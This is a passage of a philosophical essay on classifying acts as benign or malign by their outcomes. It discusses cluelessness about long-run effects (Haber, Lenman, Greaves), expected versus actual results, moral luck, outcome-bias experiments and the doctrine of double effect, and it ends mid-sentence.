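An observer who judged Haber in November 1918 would have seen the gas attacks and a war that his ammonia may have prolonged. Most of the people his fertiliser would feed had not yet been born. By 2000 the fertiliser was feeding more than two people in five. An observer in 2100 may also have to count a great deal of harm from pollution. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from Haber's process, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in food. Erisman and colleagues expect the world's demand for nitrogen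 to keep growing, and in their worst case it saturates the planet.

Haber's reputation has not followed this tally. According to Friedrich (2019), in *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty*, the outrage over Ypres was immediate but brief, and Haber has been controversial for only about the last 50 years. Over those same decades his process came to feed billions of people, so his critics were evidently judging something other than his total effect on human welfare.

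We could make the verdict definite by counting only effects before a cutoff date, but any particular date is hard to justify, because a death the day after it is as bad as a death the day before. The alternative is to count all the effects, however late they come, but nobody knows what they are.

### Cluelessness

James Lenman gave this difficulty its best-known form in *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000), as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009) breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

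1. Acts that affect which people will exist usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many important acts, such as killings, plainly affect who will exist, and a very large number of trivial acts help to bring about other acts that do.
3. The effects we can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean.
4. So we have almost no idea whether the consequences of an act are good or bad overall.

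In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) illustrates the second step with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds is enough to make it a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly an effect of helping the old lady.

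The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. We also cannot assume that the good and bad effects cancel out. A person who steps left or right at each toss of a fair coin will be, on average, about 8 steps from the start after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. The expected distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. The expected imbalance between good and bad effects grows with their number in the same way, if the effects are independent and similar in size. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act has better actual consequences than another.

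Even a complete record of what happened after 1908 could not show us what would have happened without Haber. We need both to judge his effects, so we would have to guess at the other history, which would soon have had different people in it, including different politicians and generals.

### The symmetry of unknown effects

Greaves's own reply to Lenman is to judge acts by their expected rather than actual consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable effects.

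Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle contradicts itself if applied without restriction. If someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the chance that it is red could be one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, or much less if we divide them into red, blue, green and so on. Greaves answers that some restricted version must still be true, because doctors rely on one when they draw conclusions from medical trials.

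The symmetry breaks down in what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. The nets save children, which may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do.

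The water case has the same structure. After so many deaths, the city may build better waterworks, or its residents may stop trusting the taps and drink from dirty wells. Haber's fertiliser is a clearer example because its main effect is a larger population. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails anyway, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

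Where the symmetry holds, we can ignore the dictator when deciding whether to help the old lady, because he is equally likely either way. But we can't ignore him when judging whether helping her turned out well for humanity, because his effects would outweigh all the others. The reply therefore works for judging an act by its expected outcomes, which is different from judging it by its total actual effects.

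### Discounting

Another reply is to give later effects less weight simply because they are later, so that the very distant future hardly affects the verdict. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a century from now counts for 37% of a life today, and a life in 1,000 years counts for about one part in 21,000.

Discounting future effects at 1% a year has troubling moral implications. One death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths 1,000 years from now, and the economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible". If Haber's effects were discounted from the date of his patent, a man killed by gas in 1915 would count two and a half times as much as a man fed by fertiliser in 2008, only because the death came earlier. Discounting may also fail to stop distant effects from deciding the verdict. If the stakes are the same every year, 37% of the total weight still falls after the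 first century, which is enough to reverse a close verdict.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, add that discounting wrongly weights effects by when they occur, since we can be more clueless about an early effect than a later one. A doctor may know that a treatment will give a patient cataracts in 20 years but have no idea how it will affect the patient's marriage next month.

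### Setting unclear effects aside

Kollin and colleagues propose that we bracket the effects we are clueless about and decide on the rest. They represent cluelessness by a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and work through a choice between two charities. One saves a child from malaria, worth 10 units, and the other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. With the wish charity the probability of depletion is 0.3, so the expected total is:

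1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

With the malaria charity, the probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, because more people may use more resources. Its expected total therefore lies between 15 and −60, and we can't say which charity is better overall. If we bracket the future, the malaria charity is better, with a score of 10 against 1.

Kollin and colleagues develop two versions. The bottom-up version leaves out each person for whom we are clueless and adds up the effects on everyone else. This can favour an option that is worse in every possible state of the world, so they prefer a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom we are not clueless. The main objection to both is that they can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking might make a series of trades that gave up value for nothing. Kollin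 and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that avoids this.

Cycles matter less to an observer who compares one act with one baseline, since a cycle needs at least three options. Bracketing also gives a sensible result in the water case. We know what happened to the 1,000 and the 50, we set aside their descendants, and the act is benign by 950 lives. Bracketing is less useful for Haber, because we can't set aside population growth without also setting aside most of the people he is supposed to have benefited.

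Setting aside effects we are clueless about also risks rewarding ignorance. We may be clueless about an effect because nobody could trace it or because nobody has looked. A factory that never tests the river below its outflow should not get a better label than one that does. An observer who sets aside an effect therefore needs some reason to think that a reasonable investigation would not have made it clearer.

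### Whether anyone can know the total

Nobody can know whether most acts are good or bad for humanity over all time. The possible exceptions are events that would settle the distant future. If an agent killed everyone, we could call the act malign by the survival rule without tracing its later effects. But as Kollin and colleagues report, Friederich (2025) argues that the paths from ordinary acts to such events are too complex to follow. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could prevent a war, or it could weaken deterrence and start one.

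This ignorance doesn't make the classification incoherent. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey 2012) compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world, which doesn't show that there is no external world. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consequentialism and cluelessness* makes the related point that the question of what matters comes before whether we can track it. The determinacy test likewise requires a rule to give one verdict, which can exist even if nobody can find out what it is.

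The sum over all time may still fail that test for other reasons. If humanity never dies out, the sum may not be a finite number, in which case "larger" and "smaller" may have no clear meaning. If the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact about exactly how history would have gone without the act. Both problems are much less serious over a limited period. An observer can therefore say that the agent in the water case prevented 950 deaths by the end of the year, compared with leaving the water untreated, and can defend stopping there because the evidence doesn't support a comparison over any longer period. The observer has no way to tell whether the same act was good for humanity in the long run, although the question is meaningful.

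## Actual results, expected results and luck

An observer who credits the agent in the water case with 950 fewer deaths is judging the act by its actual results, which the agent could not have known when it put the substance in the water. We could instead judge the act by its expected outcome, which is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability on the evidence at the time. Or we could judge it by the results the agent believed it would have.

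Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, describes a driver who comes to a familiar junction in the middle of the night. If she speeds through, she may get home in time to send an email that saves many people money, but there is a small chance of a fatal crash with a car she can't see. In fact no car is coming, so speeding through does no harm, though it may still be a bad risk given the evidence. If she is certain that the road is empty, speeding through is safe by her own beliefs, however careless those are.

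Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists, including Mason, hold that it is the one a sensible person would choose given the unavoidable limits on what the agent can know. Subjectivists hold that it is the one the agent thinks is morally appropriate.

### The doctor and the three drugs

Frank Jackson's case of the doctor and the three drugs, published in 1991, is the usual argument against objectivism. A doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

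Suppose leaving John untreated scores 0, partial relief 8, a complete cure 10 and death −1,000. For simplicity, suppose drug A is certain to bring partial relief.

| Drug | Result if B is the cure | Result if C is the cure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

If B is the cure, it would turn out best, by 10 points to 8. Jill should still prescribe A, although she knows in advance that A can't be the best of the three. If she tried for the drug most likely to turn out best, she would have to choose between B and C, with an even chance of killing a man who has a rash. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact score for death, because B has a better expected result than A only if death scores more than 6, which is over half the score for a cure.

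Fred Feldman, an objectivist, accepts the other conclusion in a case with the same structure. He says the right act is the one that would turn out best. Mason concedes that the example alone doesn't refute Feldman. Jackson argued that a moral theory has to guide action, and that it can't do this by pointing to facts the agent doesn't have.

Holly Smith showed that prospectivism has the same difficulty. In Mason's adaptation of her example, Jill can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will probably cause the patient to lose a foot. One of the other two will cure the patient and the other will kill them. A more reasonable doctor could work out from the evidence which drug is the cure, but Jill can't. The first drug is not the best choice on the evidence, yet Jill would be reckless to try either of the others.

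Mason therefore bases her argument on a distinction between goodness and rightness. Goodness belongs to states of affairs, whoever brought them about, while rightness concerns what someone ought to do. She thinks a ranking of options by rightness has to allow for risk. This fits the difference between labelling outcomes and labelling acts. John's recovery would be a good outcome even if Jill had gambled on drug B, but the gamble would still be a bad act. Compared with leaving him untreated, prescribing B would then be benign in result and malign in expectation.

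### The water case before the act

The same is true of the water case if the substance was dangerous enough. Suppose that, on the evidence before the act, there was a 10% chance that it would kill 20,000 people and a 90% chance that it would kill 50. The expected number of deaths was:

0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 2,000 + 45 = 2,045

If the agent had done nothing, 1,000 people would have died. The act raised the expected number of deaths by 1,045, so it was malign in expectation, but it turned out to prevent 950 deaths, so its actual result was benign.

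The expected result of an act can differ from its most likely result. This act had a 90% chance of turning out well, so an observer who saw only this city would probably have seen a good result. If agents in ten cities took the same gamble, on average one city would lose 20,000 people and the other nine would lose 50 each. That is 20,450 deaths, compared with 10,000 if all ten agents had done nothing. Acting would have the lower expected death toll only if the chance of disaster were below about 4.8%.

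An act can also be benign in expectation but malign in result. If a substance had only a 1% chance of killing 20,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be about 250, and using it would be benign in expectation. If the 20,000 people did die, using it would be malign in result by 19,000 deaths.

Mason mentions maximin as an alternative to averaging. This is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, and she thinks it may be more appropriate when the risks fall disproportionately on one group. By that rule the act is malign even if the chance of disaster is one in a million, because 20,000 deaths are worse than 1,000. Classifying acts by expected results therefore also requires choosing a rule for handling risk. But it lets us classify some acts whose actual results we can't judge because of our cluelessness about the distant future.

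If we judge the act by what the agent expected instead, the label depends on who the agent was. The act was malign if it was done by the poisoner, who meant to kill the whole city and expected a massacre, but not if it was done by the factory manager, who never wondered what was in the drum and expected no deaths. An observer who doesn't know which of them did it can't apply this standard, but can still say that on the evidence the act was a bad risk.

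### Luck in results

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with Hal and Peter, who drink beer in a bar and then drive home drunk on icy roads. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a young girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison for vehicular manslaughter.

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argued that praise or blame for an action must belong to the intention, the bodily movement or the actual consequences. He ruled out the movement, because shooting a bird and shooting a man both involve pulling a trigger, and the consequences, because they depend on fortune. But he observed that people still praise and blame each other for consequences, and he thought this was useful because punishing intentions alone would turn every court into an inquisition.

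Most philosophers took up the problem of moral luck only after Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published papers on it in 1976, according to *The Problem of Moral Luck*, the opening chapter of a book by Robert Hartman. Williams introduced the phrase *moral luck* and expected it to sound like a contradiction. His main example was a partly fictional Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to become a painter without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thought only success could justify the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes this argument as weaker than Nagel's.

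Nagel defined moral luck as continuing to judge people for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. Hartman reports Dana Nelkin's objection that this definition concerns the blame people actually give. The philosophical question is whether that blame is deserved. In that sense, moral luck exists only if Peter deserves more blame than Hal.

The argument that he doesn't is short:

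1. People deserve blame only for what they can control.
2. Two equally reckless drivers control the same things. Whether a pedestrian steps into the road is not one of them.
3. So the driver who kills someone deserves no more blame than the one who doesn't.

Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, sees a contradiction in common sense, because we find the argument persuasive and still blame a reckless driver more if he kills someone. Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The case against moral luck*, also grant that there seems to be a morally significant difference between reckless driving that kills and reckless driving that doesn't. The difference is much harder to see when neither driver is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives the example of two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road, and suggests that we would be reluctant to think worse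 of that driver.

The argument's main difficulty is that its first step excludes too much. Besides luck in results, Nagel described luck in one's circumstances, in one's character and in the causes of one's choices. Suppose a third man was drinking with Hal and Peter and would have driven home too, but his wife had taken his car keys, which he didn't control. If control is all that matters, he seems to deserve as much blame as they do, and a man who is reckless because of how he grew up may deserve less. Anyone who uses the first step to argue that Hal and Peter are equally to blame has to explain why it doesn't also apply to the third man, or accept that it does.

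### Two replies that keep the blame equal

One reply is that luck affects how many things people are answerable for, but not how much they are to blame. Michael Zimmerman, who also defends prospectivism, distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Peter has to answer for a girl's death and Hal only for a damaged tree, but they were equally reckless. The difference in scope explains why Peter, unlike Hal, owes the girl's family an apology and compensation. It doesn't justify sending Peter to prison and only fining Hal, unless punishment should depend on scope.

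A second reply is that luck affects what we know about people. In real life we rarely know that two drivers were equally reckless, so a death is some evidence that the driver who caused it was going faster or paying less attention. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that a bad result is a reasonable clue that the decision was bad when we don't know what the decision-maker knew.

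A single good result is hardly any evidence that an agent chose prudently, though a single disaster is strong evidence that it took a bad risk. Suppose an observer of the water case doesn't know whether the agent used the substance with a 10% chance of disaster or the one with a 1% chance, and thinks the two equally likely. If 20,000 people die, the probability that it was the riskier substance rises from 50% to 91%. If only 50 die, that probability falls to 48%.

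The second reply doesn't apply to Hal and Peter if we stipulate that they drove in exactly the same way, because then we learn nothing about Peter from the girl's death. The reply may still explain why we feel that Peter is worse, because people who have learned to treat bad results as signs of bad conduct may keep doing so even when they already know everything about the conduct.

Under either reply, we can still call the result of Peter's drive malign and the result of Hal's nearly harmless. Luck is a problem for classifying by outcomes only when we go from classifying the outcome to classifying the agent.

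### Experiments on wrongness and punishment

Cushman tested whether people judge wrongness and punishment by different standards. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether the partner is burned or lets go in time. Eight such stories gave 64 scenarios, and each volunteer read eight of them on a website. The first three experiments had 1,120 participants. Some rated how wrong the act was, and others rated how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment.

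The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained in the first two experiments.

| Judgement | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Actual harm had little effect on judgements of wrongness and permissibility but a considerable effect on judgements of blame and punishment. Even for punishment, it explained less than the agent's belief did. Belief also mattered more than desire for every question. Cushman points out that serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, and compares this with merely hoping that a cake is poisoned when you have no reason to think so.

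These scenarios all ended in harm or no harm, never in a benefit, so the results may not apply to people who do good by accident. A more recent review, Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, adds praise and judgements of character to the list of judgements in which people give different weights to minds and outcomes.

In another of Cushman's experiments, people were more likely to spare a would-be killer prison when the intended victim happened to die of another cause. This influence of outcomes is hard to defend on any theory. In the story, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed. In the other he dies because he is allergic to hazelnuts, which were already in the salad. Of the 200 people who read the first version, 19.5% gave the runner no prison time, compared with 34.5% of the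 200 who read the second. When Cushman repeated the experiment with 100 people for each version, the figures were 16% and 45%.

His explanation is that when someone dies, people look for the cause, and some stop once they find the hazelnuts, without considering the attempted murder. He cautions that the experiment used only one pair of stories. If this explanation is right, people sometimes let a would-be murderer off because the victim died of something else. Someone who believes in moral luck has no reason to welcome that, since the poisoner did not cause the death.

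### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey asked the narrower question of whether a decision's result changes people's opinion of the thinking behind it. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble can expect to live to 65. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to those who survive, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, against 10 without it, so it was benign in expectation whatever happened.

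On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in their results, they rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

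The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a roulette wheel, about which nobody could have known more than the participants did. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants still rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had decided, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are larger than the original study's, but the comparison is rough because Baron and Hershey showed every student both results, and many students repeated their earlier answers. FORRT's *Outcome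 bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other replication attempt. Lewis and Simmons (2020) nevertheless call the tendency pervasive and cite work that found it in ethical judgements.

The replication casts some doubt on the word *bias*. Only 44 participants thought the result probably or definitely should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. Most of the others openly endorsed considering the result. These participants were mistaken if the question was how well the physician had reasoned, because he had to decide without knowing the result, but not obviously mistaken if they took it to be whether the operation had been good for the patient. Calling an act benign is ambiguous in the same way unless the observer specifies whether the judgment is about its actual or expected result.

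### Whose evidence?

Judging an agent by expected outcomes may seem to make its state of mind relevant again. The substance in the water was in fact going to kill 50 people, so the 10% chance of 20,000 deaths existed only relative to what somebody knew or could have known.

Mason separates an expected result into beliefs about the situation, probabilities and values. For each, we can use what the agent actually thinks or what it would be reasonable to think. Jackson uses the agent's actual beliefs, but these could be crazy. Mason prefers the beliefs of a reasonable person in the agent's circumstances. She doesn't require perfect rationality, partly because perfectly rational agents would never get into some of the situations that real people face.

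In Mason's version, evidence can be available to someone who doesn't believe it. If a report on the substance was on the factory manager's desk, the risk of disaster was part of his evidence even if he never opened the report. If an engineer and a poisoner had the same report, their acts had the same expected outcome, so this standard passes the independence test.

But which evidence counts as available still depends on the agent. The report might be in a language the manager can't read or in an archive abroad, or he might have had ten minutes to decide. So we need to know something about what he could read, find and understand, though not what he wanted. It isn't clear that any evidence is available to a sleepwalker.

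An agent may also know more than anyone else. Suppose the engineer had run her own tests and ruled out the disaster. The expected number of deaths was then 50 on her evidence, which made the act benign, but 2,045 on everyone else's, which made it malign. Mason discusses a similar conflict in a case from Peter Graham. You have promised to turn on a light at six o'clock, and all your evidence indicates that it isn't six yet. A friend who knows it is six tells you that you are obliged to turn on the light. Graham concludes that obligations depend on the facts and not on your evidence. Mason replies that the friend's statement is short for a claim about what the friend's own evidence supports.

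We can treat "malign in expectation" as short for a claim of the same kind if we say whose evidence we mean. When the agent is unknown, the best choice is the public evidence, which is what a competent investigator could have found at the time. Using this evidence requires no facts about the agent's mind. It may be unfair to the engineer, which is a reason to apply the label to her act and not to her.

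Observers who use public evidence have to estimate how probable an outcome was after they know the result, and this distorts their estimates. Baron and Hershey cite experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated the probability that people who didn't know would give to that ending. Someone who judges the water case after only 50 deaths is therefore likely to underestimate how probable the disaster looked beforehand, and should take the 10% from records made before the act, if there are any.

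## Whether intention changes the moral status of an act

Two acts can have the same actual and expected results even if the agents have different intentions. Many people think the difference in intention can make one act permissible and the other impermissible. Whether an act is permissible is separate from whether its effects are benign, since an impermissible act can turn out well.

Mill thought that intention bears on the morality of an act, while motive bears only on the worth of the agent. In a footnote about a tyrant, he wrote that "the morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention", meaning what the agent wills to do.

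This leaves open whether agents intend the side effects they foresee. If they do, two people who knowingly cause the same results have the same intentions, and an observer needs to know only what each expected. The doctrine of double effect treats a foreseen side effect as unintended and holds that this can make the act permissible.

### Four conditions and two bombers

*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas thought that a private citizen may never kill intentionally, but may use lethal force to save his own life if the attacker's death is a side effect. The doctrine still guides soldiers and doctors. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) cites the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war and the American Medical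 Association's guidance, which accepts painkillers that may hasten death if the goal is to relieve suffering.

The usual test case is a pair of bombers. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) discusses a version in which both are fighting in a just war, and each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital. Each raid destroys both buildings, kills the children and leads to victory. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering, and he bombs the facility only because that will cause an explosion large enough to kill them. The two make the same movements and cause the same deaths. They even have the same ultimate aim, so it isn't obvious that one has a better motive than the other.

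In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley takes four conditions from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*. An act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets all four.

| Condition | Tactical bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The act itself is morally good or indifferent. | Met: he sets out to destroy a military facility. | Not met: he sets out to kill children. |
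| 2. The agent does not will the bad effect but merely permits it. | Met | Not met: he wills the deaths as a means. |
| 3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one. | Met | Not met: he uses the deaths to bring about the surrender. |
| 4. The good effect compensates for the bad one. | Met if victory is important enough | The same |

Whether an act meets the first condition depends on how we describe the act. If "the act itself" means only a bodily movement, such as pressing a button, every act meets it. Roughley therefore takes the phrase to mean the act as the agent intends it, and the table uses his reading. But on this reading, the first condition depends on the agent's mind as much as the second does.

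An observer could apply a causal reading of the third condition without knowing the pilot's mind. Suppose the tactical bomber destroys the facility, but the enemy surrenders out of horror at the children's deaths. The deaths caused the victory, so on the causal reading his raid was impermissible. Roughley points out that, on this reading, the raid would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing, which is absurd. McMahan discusses a similar case and agrees that the way a raid happens to end a war can't show that the pilot was wrong to drop the bombs. If we instead ask what the pilot regarded as a means, the third condition adds nothing to the second.

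The fourth condition, proportion, treats the bombers alike. Moschella thinks it depends on whether accepting the side effect would break some other moral rule, such as fairness, and not necessarily on adding up lives. Her test for a raid near civilians is whether the attackers would still bomb the target if it were next to a camp holding their own captured soldiers. If they wouldn't, they are treating the enemy's civilians unfairly. Once an observer has chosen a standard of proportion, they can often apply it without knowing what a pilot intended.

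### Thomson and Kamm

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may carry out a bombing raid that would destroy a facility and also kill children. A believer in the doctrine of double effect would apparently have to reply that it depends on which of the two he would be trying to do. Thomson called this reply a "queer performance". In her view, the pilot can't learn what he may do by examining his intentions, because the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the world outside him.

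Thomson's case of Alfred combines an intended harm with a good result. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her. If his intention made that impermissible, morality would seem to require him to let her die.

Thomson, quoted in Cavanaugh's *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* (2014), says that defenders of the doctrine of double effect fail to distinguish whether someone may do a thing from whether doing it shows that person to be bad. Mill drew a similar distinction, but he assigned only motive to the judgment of the agent, whereas Thomson assigns intention to it as well.

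Frances Kamm argued from the victims' point of view. The children die in the same way whether the pilot is a tactical bomber or a terror bomber. If the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, she thought, the effects on the terror bomber's victims can't be a reason to forbid the terror bomber from dropping his. The victims have no right that he stay at home merely because his reasons are bad.

Thomson also offered a counterexample to the doctrine. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert the trolley but may not push a large man into its path to stop it. The doctrine explains the difference, since only pushing the man uses someone's death to save the five. Thomson then imagined that the side track loops back to the five, so that diverting the trolley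 saves them only if it hits the one person and stops. She thought the bystander may still divert it, because an extra bit of track can't matter so much.

McMahan has never shared the intuition that the bystander may divert the trolley onto the loop. He asks us to suppose that after diverting it, she finds she has time to free the person on the track. Her plan needs his body there to stop the trolley, so she would have to refuse. McMahan sees no important difference between refusing to free him and pushing the large man. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt that she was permitted to divert the trolley in the first place, but the example doesn't force Thomson's supporters to agree.

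### Deciding and appraising

*Intention and Permissibility* contains separate essays on the question by T. M. Scanlon and Dancy. Scanlon tries to explain why the doctrine appeals to people if it is false. His explanation is that we use moral principles both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to appraise how someone decided. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to make money. Appraising her decision, we say that she cared too much about money. But if she had asked us beforehand why she shouldn't break the promise, we would have said "because you promised". So the act is wrong because of the promise, and her greed explains how she came to do it.

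Scanlon applies this to war. He thinks soldiers may use force that will kill civilians only if it serves a military objective, they take care to keep the deaths few, and the deaths are proportionate to the objective. Bombing people's homes to break public morale is wrong because it lacks this justification, whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys a munitions plant and also breaks morale is permissible if it would have been permissible as a raid on the plant alone. If he is right, the two bombers in the standard case are equally permitted to attack the plant, though we may blame the terror bomber for his reasons.

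Scanlon's principle leaves out intention, but whether an act is permissible still depends on more than its outcome. If a raid on houses and a raid on a munitions plant each killed 100 civilians and ended the war on the same day, their results could be equally good, but the principle would allow only the second. To apply it, an observer would need to know what the pilots hit and how the raid served the war, but not what the pilots intended.

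Scanlon gives a similar account of rescues. A driver hears that a car carrying medicine has broken down, and that a patient will die unless he restarts it. He also knows that if the patient dies soon, surgeons can use the organs to save five other people. He must still help the patient. According to the doctrine, this is because driving past in order to provide the organs would mean intending the patient's death. Scanlon argues instead that each of us has a special claim to our own body, so other people's need for our organs doesn't create an exception to the duty to rescue us. Both explanations imply that the driver must help, so we can't use this case to choose between them.

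Two cases from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, which Wołk quotes, challenge Scanlon's diagnosis. One pilot carries out a terror raid purely to end the war and reduce total civilian deaths, and disregards the money she will get for it. Another bombs an ammunition factory for the same amount of money and doesn't care about the civilians nearby. The second pilot's reasons are plainly worse. If defenders of the doctrine were simply mistaking bad reasoning for a bad act, we would expect them to judge the first pilot's raid less harshly. They still condemn it because she intends the deaths.

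### What Scanlon leaves to intention

In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, a review of Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Lillehammer (2010) says Scanlon still thinks that intentions matter in two ways. One is that they help predict what an agent will do. If the hospital is still standing after the raid, the terror bomber has a reason to come back and the tactical bomber doesn't. Moschella similarly notes that the tactical bomber will, if he can, attack when fewer civilians are about or use a more accurate bomb. In this role, intentions are evidence about results, and we wouldn't need them if we knew enough to estimate the results well.

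Intention also affects what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for his reasons. Suppose a man tells a close friend his strategy for winning an election, and she lets him go on although she secretly intends to run for the same office. Her intention is part of why she does wrong, but Scanlon thinks the more basic wrong is that she lets him confide in her on a false assumption. In other cases, an act is permissible even though its meaning is bad. For example, a gangster who for once pays for his restaurant meal, just to show off, gives the owner the money he owes him but doesn't respect him.

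Lillehammer doubts that an act's meaning is always separate from its permissibility. If I truthfully tell your friends that judges threw you out of a talent competition, and I do it only to humiliate you, my intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation. Most people who understood what was happening would need no further explanation of why it was wrong. He also describes a bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. He thinks it would not be absurd to hold that this bomber acts impermissibly, even if tactical and terror bombing were morally equal. So even if the doctrine is wrong about harm as a means, it may still sometimes matter whether someone pursues harm as an end.

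### Replies on behalf of intention

McMahan thinks Thomson's pilot is a misleading example. Someone who honestly wants to know whether he may bomb usually hasn't formed an intention yet, so he wouldn't find one by looking inward. A terror bomber who has already made up his mind might instead be asking whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and the answer is no. Likewise, Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her.

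Alfred's false belief complicates this answer, because while he believes the medicine is poison he has no decent reason to give it to his wife. McMahan replies that a loving Alfred who reasonably took it for poison would have no decent reason either. Whether Alfred may give it to her has no single answer, since "permissible", like "right", can be relative to the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs. This weakens Thomson's example, because much of its persuasiveness depends on our knowing the medicine is a cure.

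Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, adds that people sometimes have to examine their own intentions. An interrogator who has resolved never to torture, but is under pressure to get results, needs to ask himself what he is really trying to do to the prisoner. Holton admits that this alone doesn't restore the doctrine, because we may need to watch our intentions even if they don't make our acts right or wrong.

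Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose, and that we can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the case of a man who could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice, but who would gain nothing by it and doesn't see her need as a reason to help. On Scanlon's view, the man can't choose to save her, so he seems to do nothing wrong in letting her die. McMahan takes this to refute the view, and it is hard to see how Scanlon could accept that result.

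Warren Quinn argues that our right not to be harmed is stronger against people who intend to harm us than against people who merely foresee that they will. In his view, the children in the hospital could object that the terror bomber is using their deaths, a complaint they couldn't make against the tactical bomber. Kamm denies that there is such a right and says the terror bomber's victims have no such complaint.

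McMahan's Altruistic Killer is an attempt to break this deadlock. It runs as follows:

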